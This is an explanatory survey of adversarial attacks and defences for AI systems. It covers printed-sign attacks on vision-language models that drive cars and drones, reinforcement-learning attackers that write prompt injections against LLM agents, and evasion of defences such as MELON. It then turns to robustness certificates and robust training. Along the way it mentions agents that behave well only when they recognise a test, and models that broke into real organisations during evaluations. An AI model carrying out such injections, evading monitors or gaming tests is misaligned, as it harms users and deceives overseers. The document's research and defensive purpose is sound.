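Printed words can mislead a model that understands text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested printed signs against driving and flying systems that use a general vision-language model to make decisions. They attacked GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, which has public weights. They used both as released, with no reinforcement learning on those tasks, so the results are about acting systems in general rather than reinforcement learning policies specifically.

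The attacker can show a sign to the camera, but can't touch the vehicle or read the model's weights. It does know the task and the standing instructions given to the model, and can try signs on the model beforehand. The search has two stages:

1. A second language model proposes short phrases and revises them after seeing which ones worked on a set of images. This produces a list of up to ten phrases.
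2. An optimiser samples combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the best, and samples again near those.

The search looks for one sign that works on the whole set of images. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | 0% | 72.8% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
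| Finding a police car from a drone (CloudTrack) | 0% | 95.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Choosing a driving action (DriveLM) | 6.2% | 81.8% | 29.4% | 54.7% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Press reports, including The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, gave 68.1% for the landing task. That figure comes from the first version of the paper, and the revised version gives 72.75%. The model only answered questions about still images, so neither figure is a rate of unsafe landings. In a separate test, Burbano's team flew a simulated drone. With no sign on either of two roofs, the drone always chose the safer one, but when the hazardous roof had a sign reading "Safe to land", it landed there in 92% of runs.

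The DriveLM test also used no moving cars. The model received photographs from a public driving dataset and chose an action. For the robot car, Burbano and colleagues printed the signs and photographed them with the car's own camera, in different positions and lighting. In one case, GPT-4o's output stated that driving forward could cause a collision but still told the car to proceed because of the sign's instruction.

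The runs without a sign matter because InternVL already gave the attacker's answer to 29.4% of the DriveLM images in those runs, so the sign added only about 25 percentage points. The robot-car tests would have been more convincing with a neutral sign as an extra control. A comparison on the landing images partly fills that gap. The sign worked on 6.3% of GPT-4o's images with less suitable words in optimised colours, 25.5% with good words in plain colours, and 72.75% with good words in optimised colours, so having some sign on the roof isn't enough.

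A sign can also fit one view too closely. When Burbano's team designed a separate sign for each landing image, success rose to 84.35% on those images but fell to 48.44% on new ones. The sign designed for many images worked on 71.38% of new ones. A tester who measures success only on the images used to design the attack will overestimate how well it works.

They also tried an ordinary pixel patch on a third model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image caused wrong landing choices in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% did so in 40%. They suggest that small patches have little influence on a model that reasons in steps about the whole scene. But they didn't test LLaVA with signs, and a better patch attack might have caused more errors, so this is weak evidence that such models resist patches.

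### Training an attacker against a software agent

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files or send e-mail. The text it observes includes the user's request and whatever the tools return. A stranger who can write part of that text, perhaps in a calendar invitation, can add their own instructions, which is called *prompt injection*. An agent asked to summarise an inbox might follow an instruction in one of the messages and forward the user's files.

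A second language model can learn to write such instructions, treating the victim as part of its environment as any learned attacker does. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes this as a Markov decision process with the state

sₜ = (g, c, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here g is what the attacker wants the agent to do, c describes the user's task, and a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the words or word fragments written so far, with each action adding one more. The attacker receives a reward only when the text is complete and the agent has read it. The reward depends on whether the agent carried out the injected instruction and whether it finished the user's task. A developer running the test can check both, but a real attacker often can't tell whether the agent finished the user's task.

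*PISmith* (2026) uses a simpler reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), lets the attacker write K texts for the same task and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to learn from that group. When each text succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

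1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ

With K = 8 and s = 0.2, the attacker can learn from 83% of groups. With s = 0.001, it can learn from only 0.8%. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) identifies this as the reason such training stalls against the most robust models. A victim can therefore look secure because the attacker never started learning. Wang and colleagues had the same problem in Go and solved it by first training their attacker against weak versions of KataGo. *Climbing the Hill* likewise trains its attacker with a curriculum, a series of tasks ordered by difficulty.

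The tester should also train the attacker on some tasks and measure it on others. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a test that trains a new attacker against each defended model, then gives it eight attempts at each of 108 tasks it hasn't seen. Success on these tasks shows that the attacker has learned something more general than a few phrases that happened to work in training.

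### Twelve published defences

Most developers of defences have used weaker tests than this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve defences. For most of them, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences add instructions to the model's input, some train the model on known attacks, some filter suspicious text, and others run a hidden check. The study compared defences rather than ways of training the underlying models, so it doesn't isolate any effect of training those models with reinforcement learning.

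Nasr and colleagues chose an attack for each of the twelve defences from four types: gradients, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human testers. Most defences failed more than 90% of the time. Meta SecAlign, which trains a model on examples of prompt injection, had let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks, but the guided search succeeded against it in 96% of cases. The most resistant filter, PIGuard, failed in 71% of cases. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get harmful answers out of the model, so their results are less relevant to agents that act.

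Results against the MELON defence show why an attack has to be designed for the defence it targets. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from injected text. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker did. The informed attacker wrote text that triggered the harmful action only in the first run.

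People were even more successful than the search. In a competition with more than 500 participants, they defeated every challenge, and on a selected subset they collectively succeeded in all cases, compared with 69% for the search. Yet most individual attempts failed. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them at the 0.4% rate would still have a 98% chance of at least one success. MELON would hardly help against that attacker, though it would help against someone with a single attempt, so the threat model needs to limit the number of attempts. MELON also didn't help on one setting of GPT-5, where the success rate was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it.

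### OpenAI's GPT-Red

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and a varied group of defending models against each other. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned it for resisting and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train its GPT-5.6 models, so they provide direct evidence about systems trained against an adversary, unlike the robots that learned by imitation.

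GPT-Red found successful attacks against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Nasr's team found the reverse, but with different attackers, targets and tasks. OpenAI also let GPT-Red attack an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

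Help Net Security also reports OpenAI's most favourable result, that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, and retrained versions of KataGo also beat the adversaries they had trained against. A new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a better test. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a set of "stronger" injections still succeeded. Both figures are the developer's own, so an independent team should repeat the tests.

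Gleave is more optimistic now than he was in his work on robots and Go. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he discusses a test by FAR.AI, which he now leads, of about 1,500 combinations of jailbreaking techniques on four commercial models. None worked reliably across a whole category of harm on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds did on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so passing the test meets only a minimum standard.

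Gleave thought for a decade that the problem was probably unsolvable, but now believes that defenders have the advantage when someone wants detailed, harmful help from a language model over a long conversation. The attacker has to keep the model producing harmful answers for thousands of words without triggering a monitor. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker may need only a single e-mail or payment.

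### Why these systems are harder to test

An attacker can change a lean reading by 0.04, but there is no equivalent for a sentence. Adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while rewriting the whole sentence may preserve it. In one of Burbano's examples, DriveLM ignored a sign saying "Proceed" in one set of colours but obeyed the same word in another. A tester can limit where the attacker writes, how much it writes, and how many attempts it gets, but these limits don't make the permitted texts similar to one another. Nasr's team also found gradient-based attacks unreliable on text.

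It can also be hard to tell whether the system has failed. A fall is easy to define, but a car that turns left in response to a sign may be in danger or may be following a road worker's directions. Burbano and colleagues defined DriveLM's correct action as its most common answer over eleven runs without a sign. Their success rate therefore measures how often the sign produced the answer the attacker wanted. That answer isn't always dangerous, although they picked scenes where a wrong action could cause a collision.

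Automatic scoring is faster than checking by hand, but a trained attacker can exploit it. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker to make a model print a particular phrase. The attacker learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, which raised its score because language models tend to copy repetition, but showed little about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand. For jailbreaks, FAR.AI asks whether the model really complied, whether the answer serves the attacker's goal, and how much of the necessary detail it contains. Checking only whether an answer starts by agreeing to help no longer works, because a model may agree and then leave out everything harmful.

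Each episode also takes much more time and work than a game of Pong. If a robot-arm trial takes two minutes, including putting the objects back, the 3,000 faultless trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 take 100 hours. These demands also limit the attacker's search. Burbano's team allowed only ten phrases, partly to reduce the number of queries, so a longer search might have found a better sign.

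A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Dalrymple and colleagues warned deceptive systems might. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten, the tester will measure a failure rate of only 0.1%. Running more of the same tests won't correct the error. Even a model that isn't deceptive may behave this way if its training included many staged attacks, because it may have learned to be careful only around text that looks staged. Testers can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real work, or by trying the attack on a live system, as OpenAI did with its vending machine.

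Tests need their own containment because both live and simulated ones can cause real harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

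## Proving that performance cannot fall below a limit

Even if a policy survives many attacks, a stronger one may exist that nobody has tried. A *certificate* is a proof that performance can't fall below a stated level, whatever an attacker within a given threat model does.

### Bounds from above and below

Suppose the balancing robot earns up to 1,000 points by staying up, and the best attack the tester has found cuts its average return to 620. An attacker could use the same attack, so 620 is an upper bound on the worst-case return. If someone also proves that no attacker with the same budget can push the average below 450, then 450 is a lower bound, and the true worst case lies between 450 and 620.

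A stronger attack might bring the upper bound down to 500, and a better proof might raise the lower bound to 480. The gap between them doesn't show whether the attack is weak or the proof is too cautious. If an attack pushes the average clearly below 450, either the proof is wrong or the attack has exceeded its budget. A developer who would accept an average of 450 can deploy the robot without closing the gap.

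### Certificates for single decisions

An attacker who can shift each reading by 0.04 can make the linear robot policy's score g negative, so the attempt to prove that the robot steps forward failed. If the attacker can shift each reading by at most 0.03, g stays between 0.02 and 0.32. This range is a certificate that, for this one decision, no attack within that limit can stop the robot from stepping forward.

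Neural networks are harder to bound because they aren't linear. Many consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Computing the exact range of such a network's output is NP-complete, and in practice too slow for a robot to do while moving. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) computes a cautious bound instead. The method starts with the possible range of each reading and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. A unit whose input can't change sign is linear over its range. If the input can change sign, the method encloses the unit's output between two parallel lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). The whole network then lies above a linear function, whose minimum is as easy to find as that of g. At z = −1, however, the unit outputs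 0 while the lower line gives −0.75. Such errors build up from layer to layer, which makes the bound loose.

Lütjens and colleagues apply this to DQN agents, which estimate the value Q of each action. The agent receives an altered observation õ and knows that the true state s is within ε of it. It chooses

a* = the action a with the highest Q_L(õ, a),  where Q_L(õ, a) ≤ Q(s, a) for every s within ε of õ

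Suppose an agent estimates a value of 0.9 for passing close to a pedestrian, but can guarantee only 0.2 if the pedestrian's position is uncertain. A detour has an estimated value of 0.8 and a guaranteed value of 0.7. An ordinary DQN agent passes close because it chooses the highest estimate, while the certified agent takes the detour because it chooses the highest guaranteed value.

In a simulation with pedestrians, this rule reduced collisions when the agent received wrong positions. Computing the bounds took about 2 milliseconds per pass through the network, compared with 1 for an ordinary pass. In CartPole, random errors of up to 0.25 lowered the return from 199 to 141, and the rule with ε = 0.05 raised it to 180. The certificate didn't guarantee this improvement, because the errors were up to five times as large as ε. With ε above about 0.1, the agent in the pedestrian simulation ran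 away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think the permitted range then included states unlike any in training, where the network's estimates were wrong. Even an agent with perfect estimates might freeze if every action could lead to a collision.

### Why certified actions don't certify an episode

The lower bound applies to the network's estimate of the return, which may be wrong. Lütjens and colleagues assume that the network has learned the correct values. But even correct values only give the expected return if nobody interferes after the current step. A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one, but this limit also covers only a single decision.

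Another approach is to prove that the attacker can't change the action. If every action in an episode stays the same, so does the return. But if the proof fails at one step, the robot may move into states that nobody has checked, and the guarantee no longer covers the episode. If the proof succeeds for 99% of decisions, independently of each other, the chance that it succeeds for all 1,000 steps of an episode is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. In Pong, though, many of the actions for which the proof fails could change without doing harm, because the ball is far from the paddle.

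*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* points out that even if every action in every test episode has a certificate, as in its Pong experiments, actions in episodes that start differently may not. Certifying each action also doesn't work for continuous motor commands, because almost any perturbation changes them slightly.

### Policy smoothing

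Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of the whole episode and let individual actions change. Before each action, the agent adds random noise to its own observation:

aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ + zₜ)

Here δₜ is the attacker's perturbation and zₜ is the agent's noise. The agent draws each number in zₜ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In this threat model, ε limits the attacker's perturbations over the whole episode:

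√( Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² ) ≤ ε

where ‖δₜ‖ is the ℓ2 norm.

The tester defines success, for example staying up for 1,000 steps, and measures the success rate p of the noisy policy without an attack. Kumar and colleagues proved that under any attack within the budget

P(success) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p = 0.95 and ε = σ, then Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. Subtracting ε/σ, which is 1, leaves 0.645, and Φ(0.645) is about 0.74. An attacker with this budget can't reduce the success rate below 74%.

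The formula describes the worst case. An example is a one-step game that the agent wins whenever the noise in one number is below 1.645σ, which happens 95% of the time. If an attacker raises that number by σ, the agent wins only when the noise is below 0.645σ, or 74% of the time. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that the same shift cannot lower the win rate further in any other game with the same p. Since this game reaches the bound exactly, a tighter bound would require some knowledge of the task.

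The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each certificate and used 95% confidence. If all 10,000 succeed, the 3/n rule gives p ≥ 0.9997. The guaranteed success rate is then 99% at ε = σ, but only 67% at ε = 3σ.

Applying the formula to the probability of reaching each possible score and adding up the results gives a guaranteed average return. Suppose an agent scores at least 1 in 95% of episodes and 2 in 80%, and never more than 2, so its average is 1.75. With ε = σ, the guaranteed probabilities are 0.74 and 0.44, which add up to a guaranteed average of 1.18.

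### An attacker who reacts during the episode

Smoothing already existed for image classifiers, but the standard proof doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. It requires the noisy versions of the attacked image to have the same bell-shaped distribution as those of the clean image, only shifted. This is true for classifiers because the attacker picks one perturbation before the classifier draws its noise.

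An attacker who watches an episode can learn about the noise from the victim's actions. Suppose noise in the first observation makes the robot misread a small lean as a large one and take a long step. The attacker sees the long step and perturbs the next observation more strongly, but would have saved the budget if the step had been short. The second perturbation depends on the first noise, so the two noisy observations together no longer follow a shifted copy of the original distribution.

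Kumar and colleagues first showed that the attacker gains nothing from choosing at random, because at least one of the choices must be as good as the mixture. They then worked backwards from the last step. The noise is spread equally in all directions, so the bound depends on a perturbation's length, not its direction. They could therefore replace the last two perturbations with a single one of the same combined length, and repeat this until the whole budget was in one number of the first observation. This leaves the one-step game above. This attacker is only a device for calculating the bound. Using the whole budget on the first observation would usually be a poor way to make the robot fall, because it would have 999 steps to recover.

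### How strong the certificates were

Kumar and colleagues certified agents on CartPole, Freeway, a one-point version of Pong, and Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The certificates were strong enough to be useful on Pong and CartPole, where the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score was higher than the average score of unprotected agents under an actual attack.

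Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificates allowed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. The attack may have been weak because it targeted the agent's average response to 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample. But the bound may also be loose, because Pong is a more forgiving game than the one for which the formula is exact.

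The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points. The formula allows for one perturbation ruining everything that follows, but in Pong each point is nearly a fresh start. An attacker needs a total budget √21 (about 4.6) times as large to interfere with 21 points as strongly as with one. With p = 0.95, raising the budget from σ to 4.6σ lowers the guarantee from 74% to 0.2%.

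### CROP: certifying actions and returns

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also add noise, but they certify individual actions as well as returns. Their agent averages its Q values over many noisy copies of each observation. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent's choice can't change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to

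r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) )

With σ = 0.04, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.5, r is about 0.017. Raising σ increases the first factor but brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so the best amount of noise depends on the task. In Pong, r rose and fell in a regular cycle, so a developer can see when the agent most needs strengthening.

Two methods bound the return. One adds noise throughout the episode and bounds either the average return or a percentile, such as the median. The other uses r to work out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, then searches the possible sequences for the lowest return. This search can become very large, since ten steps with two possible actions each give 1,024 sequences.

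Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a highway simulation. The robustness they could prove depended on both the game and the training method. For example, RadialRL had the strongest certificates on Freeway. Actual attacks often brought the return close to the certified bound, which suggests that in those cases neither the attack nor the proof could be improved much.

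*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) criticises CROP for giving a loose bound on the average return and for covering only attackers who don't react during the episode. Wu and colleagues also describe that bound as potentially loose, so the first criticism doesn't contradict their finding that other bounds were tight. Comparing CROP's certificates with Kumar's requires care because CROP applies ε to each step rather than to the whole episode. Over 1,000 steps, CROP therefore allows a total of √1000 × ε, or about 32 times as much.

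### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average return can hide rare disasters, so a guaranteed average may not be enough where safety matters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certified a measure that also penalises variation:

U = (1/β) · ln E[ exp(βR) ],  with β < 0

R is the return and E is the average over episodes. When β is close to zero, U is roughly the average return plus β/2 times its variance. Suppose one policy earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 0.88. The first has the higher average, 0.90, but with β = −0.6 its U is 0.868, lower than the steadier policy's 0.88. An attacker who makes returns more erratic without changing the average still lowers U.

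The method for computing the bound extends that of Mu and colleagues. An attacker makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, but the agent's noise limits how much these probabilities can change. The tester runs the noisy policy many times without an attack, then reweights the episodes as in importance sampling, but with whichever weights within that limit give the lowest U. A margin for sampling error gives the certificate 99% confidence.

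The calculation treats the whole perturbation as falling on the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this gives a valid bound for their formula. Li and colleagues assume that it also does for theirs, arguing that an early perturbation affects everything afterwards. The proof probably applies to their formula too, since it works by limiting how much an attacker can change the probability of any event, but anyone using these certificates should check.

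Li and colleagues ran experiments on Lunar Lander (σ = 0.05), CartPole (σ = 0.2) and a maintenance problem (σ = 0.5). They trained agents with different values of β and certified each one at several levels of risk aversion, including none. Cautious training generally raised the certified bound, even for the plain average. On Lunar Lander, the bound improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They plot the certified values without tabulating them, and compare them only with each other. They ran no attack to get an upper bound on worst-case performance, so the results don't show how close the certified values are to the worst case.

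The maintenance problem suggests why moderate caution helps. A machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10. Repairing it costs 2, or 5 once wear has reached 9, and the best policy is to repair it when wear reaches some threshold. Cautious training lowers the threshold. If a machine's wear is 7 but looks like 6, a policy with a threshold of 7 won't repair it, but one with a threshold of 5 will. If the threshold is too low, however, the policy spends more on repairs than it saves.

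The advantage of cautious training was greatest at large budgets, where the certificates are least informative. On Lunar Lander, the budgets went up to 1, which is 20 times σ. An attacker with budget ε can move at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 of the probability from good episodes to bad ones. This is 38% when ε = σ and 95% when ε = 4σ, which is a budget of 0.2 on Lunar Lander. Beyond that, the certified value depends almost entirely on the worst episodes in the sample, and cautious agents may simply have fewer terrible ones.

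A guaranteed U also doesn't directly limit how often a policy fails. The policy with a U of 0.868 fails in one episode out of ten. A tester concerned with falls should define success as staying upright and certify the probability of success with Kumar's formula.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate is useful only if its budget matches the threat. In the balancing robot's specification, the attacker may shift four readings by 0.04 on each of 1,000 steps. Together, these shifts have an ℓ2 length of 0.04 × √4000, or about 2.5. If the robot adds noise with σ = 0.04, ε/σ is 63 and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. Raising σ to 2.5 would restore the 74% guarantee if p were still 0.95, but the robot's starting lean is at most 0.05, so that much noise in its readings would make it fall immediately. Policy smoothing therefore can't produce a useful certificate for this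 specification. With σ = 0.04 and ε = σ, it can certify resistance to one shift of 0.04 in one reading on one step.

Many attacks don't fit such a budget at all. SHIFT replaces whole pictures, and a printed sign changes every pixel it covers. An opponent's behaviour changes what the victim observes without any limit of this kind. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, prove a bound for an attacker who controls the opponent only with probability κ at each step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim loses at most

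2κ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000κ, while the most the victim could earn is 1 / (1 − γ) = 100. The bound is therefore informative only when κ is below 0.5%, and it can't cover adversaries that control every move, like those that beat KataGo. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may not be tight when γ is close to 1.

Noise can also make a policy worse in ordinary use. Suppose the robot succeeds in 99% of episodes with σ = 0.04 and in 90% with σ = 0.08. The smaller noise guarantees a success rate of at least 91% against an attack budget of 0.04 but only 25% against a budget of 0.12, while the larger noise guarantees 78% and 41%. The developer has to decide whether better protection against the stronger attacker is worth nine more failures in every hundred ordinary episodes. The certificate applies only to the noisy policy, so a developer who switches the noise off after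 the test loses the guarantee.

A certificate based on a success rate measured in a simulator applies only to that simulator, just as a proof of safety by construction depends on its world model. But Kumar's formula needs only a measured p, so a tester can also run the noisy policy on the real robot, on the floors where it will work. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 episodes without a fall give p ≥ 0.999, which guarantees a success rate of about 98% on those floors at ε = σ.

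## Repairing a policy and testing the repair

A tester who finds a failure can give the developer the attack that caused it, and the developer can retrain the policy against an attacker. This often works against the attacker used in training. Whether it also works against other attackers and how much it reduces ordinary performance depend on the training method and need separate tests.

### The max-min objective

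Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return. Robust training looks for the policy that keeps the most return after an attacker has taken away as much as it can:

max over π of ( min over ν of V(π, ν) )

Here ν is an attacker that stays within the budget, and V(π, ν) is the average return of policy π under that attacker. Finding the inner minimum is the same search a tester runs against a frozen policy. Robust training has to repeat this search as the policy changes, and it can only prepare the policy for attacks the search finds.

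Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of the balancing policy, and only two attacks are possible.

| Version | No attack | Steady error in the lean reading | Well-timed jolt to all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 700 | 100 |
| B | 900 | 600 | 550 |

If the search finds only the steady error, training selects A, which scores 700 against it, over B, which scores 600. The developer then believes that A's worst case is 700 when it is 100. If the search finds both attacks, training selects B, whose worst case is 550.

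Zhang and colleagues found something similar on simulated robots when they tested an earlier method, which trains agents on perturbations from the fairly weak critic attack. Under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, the Hopper agent trained this way earned 291, compared with 636 for an agent with no robust training. The Walker2d agent also did worse than one with no robust training (733 against 1,086), while the Ant and HalfCheetah agents did somewhat better.

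### Training against physical disturbances

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that would still work when the real world differed from the simulator. Nobody can list every possible difference, but many act like extra forces. High friction, for example, resembles a force against the direction of motion. The researchers therefore trained a second policy to push the robot. On Hopper it pushed the foot, on Walker2d both feet, and on HalfCheetah the torso and both feet.

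Their method, RARL, alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the attacker fixed and train the robot's policy to earn more reward.
2. Hold the robot's policy fixed and train the attacker, whose reward is the negative of the robot's.

The attacker has to keep learning because a policy trained against a fixed attacker could learn to handle only that attacker. The size of the force also matters, because with no force the method is the same as ordinary training, and with too much the robot can't do the task at all and has nothing to learn from.

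Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. On HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the RARL policies earned a higher average return than ordinary ones even when no adversary disturbed them. So robust training does not always reduce ordinary performance.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the attacker in RARL may learn faster than the policy, which leads to overly aggressive pushes and unstable training. The paper proposes scoring the attacker by the cost it causes divided by the total squared size of its pushes. An attacker that doubles its force then has to cause more than four times the cost to improve its score.

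### Penalising changes of action

The method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + κ · average over o of [ max over õ within ε of o of D( π(·|o), π(·|õ) ) ]

D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. For each observation, the program searches for the permitted change that alters the action probabilities most, then adjusts the policy's weights to reduce that effect. PPO with this penalty is called SA-PPO, and DQN with a version of it is called SA-DQN.

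The search inside this penalty looks for large changes in behaviour, regardless of their consequences. Halving all the weights of the linear robot policy did not stop the attack, but it would reduce this penalty. Suppose the robot steps forward with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−10g)). When g is 0.17, the probability is 85%, and the attack lowers g to −0.03 and the probability to 43%. Halving the weights changes these probabilities to 70% and 46%. The attack then shifts the probability by 24 percentage points instead of 42, which lowers the penalty, but the robot takes the right step less often when there is no attack.

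A policy that ignores its observations incurs no penalty, which may be why a heavy penalty does so much harm. When Zhang and colleagues set κ to 1.0 on Hopper, the return without an attack was 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO agent from their main comparison. A well-chosen penalty can also help when there is no attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* reports consistent improvements on a simulated humanoid.

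### Alternating with a learned attacker

A policy can respond smoothly to small errors and still choose a dangerous route, such as one along a ledge where a single wrong step ends the episode. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained policies against an attacker that learns from the return of whole episodes. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses the same two steps as RARL, but the attacker alters the robot's observations instead of pushing its body. Each round has one PPO update for the policy and one for the attacker. The policy has to learn from the altered observations, and training it on the true states gave worse results.

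Memory helps against such an attacker because a false reading that looks normal on its own may not fit with the other readings in a sequence. In the small grid world where an attacker repeatedly sent the agent into a trap, a policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the same attacker.

On Ant, the unprotected agent earned −872 under the most damaging attack. ATLA without memory raised this to 33, and ATLA with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from earlier steps, raised it to 716. Memory alone was not enough, since an LSTM agent trained without an attacker earned −513. Adding the penalty on changes of action to ATLA with an LSTM raised the result to 3,765. On all four robots, this combination was the most robust of the agents compared.

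It is less clear how fast the attacker should learn. Liu and colleagues, who studied attackers with partial control of an opponent, warn that retraining against one attacker can make a policy worse against others. They also give examples where training the attacker and victim in turn never converges. They therefore let the attacker learn on a faster timescale than the victim, so that the victim always trains against something close to the strongest reply. In a small poker game and in robot sumo, this made training steadier and victims harder to exploit.

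*Taming the Adversary* attributes RARL's instability to an attacker that learns too fast, which seems to contradict this. The two may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues limit how often their attacker is in control. A fast-learning attacker is useful if the victim can still counter its attacks, but if they make the task impossible, training the attacker further only leaves the victim with less to learn from.

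### Estimating the worst case without running an attack

Training an attacker takes many extra episodes. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) avoid this with WocaR, a method that uses episodes the policy has already played to train a network to estimate the return under the worst attack.

For each next state s′, the program computes bounds on the policy network's output, using the kind of layer-by-layer calculation that certificates rely on. From these bounds it derives a set A(s′) of actions that an attacker within the budget might be able to cause. It then trains the worst-case estimate Q_w towards

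y = r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′)

This is the attacker's Bellman equation with actions in place of false observations. The bounds are conservative, so A(s′) may include actions that no attack could cause, which makes the estimate pessimistic. The estimate isn't a certificate, because Q_w is a trained network and may be wrong. On Walker2d and Ant, the estimates rose and fell with the actual returns under attack but were on a different scale.

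WocaR then trains the policy to increase its ordinary value plus κ times its worst-case value. Suppose a route along a ledge earns 10 points and a detour earns 8, and an attacker could reduce these to −90 and 6. With κ = 0.1, the ledge scores 10 − 9 = 1 and the detour scores 8 + 0.6 = 8.6, so the policy learns to take the detour.

The method also penalises changes of action, but it weights the penalty in each state by the gap between the best and worst action values there. In the corridor with a ledge, the penalty therefore counts a hundred times as much at the ledge as in an ordinary cell.

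WocaR needed half as many training steps as ATLA on three of the four robots and three quarters as many on Ant. Its Walker2d agent learned to lower its body, which is a sensible way to avoid falling. Another agent, trained in alternation with PA-AD, hopped on one leg. PA-AD is the attacker that chooses a direction in the space of actions, and Liang and colleagues suggest that the hopping agent may have overfitted to it.

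### Returns with and without an attack on Walker2d

Two studies tested several of these methods on Walker2d with the same limit, ε = 0.05. Zhang and colleagues ran their six kinds of attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained their own agents for *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* and ran most of the same attacks, including Zhang's learned attacker, plus PA-AD. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes.

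| Agent | Tested by | No attack | Lowest return without PA-AD | Return under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Zhang | 4,472 | 1,086 | not run |
| SA-PPO | Zhang | 4,487 | 2,908 | not run |
| ATLA | Zhang | 3,138 | 2,213 | not run |
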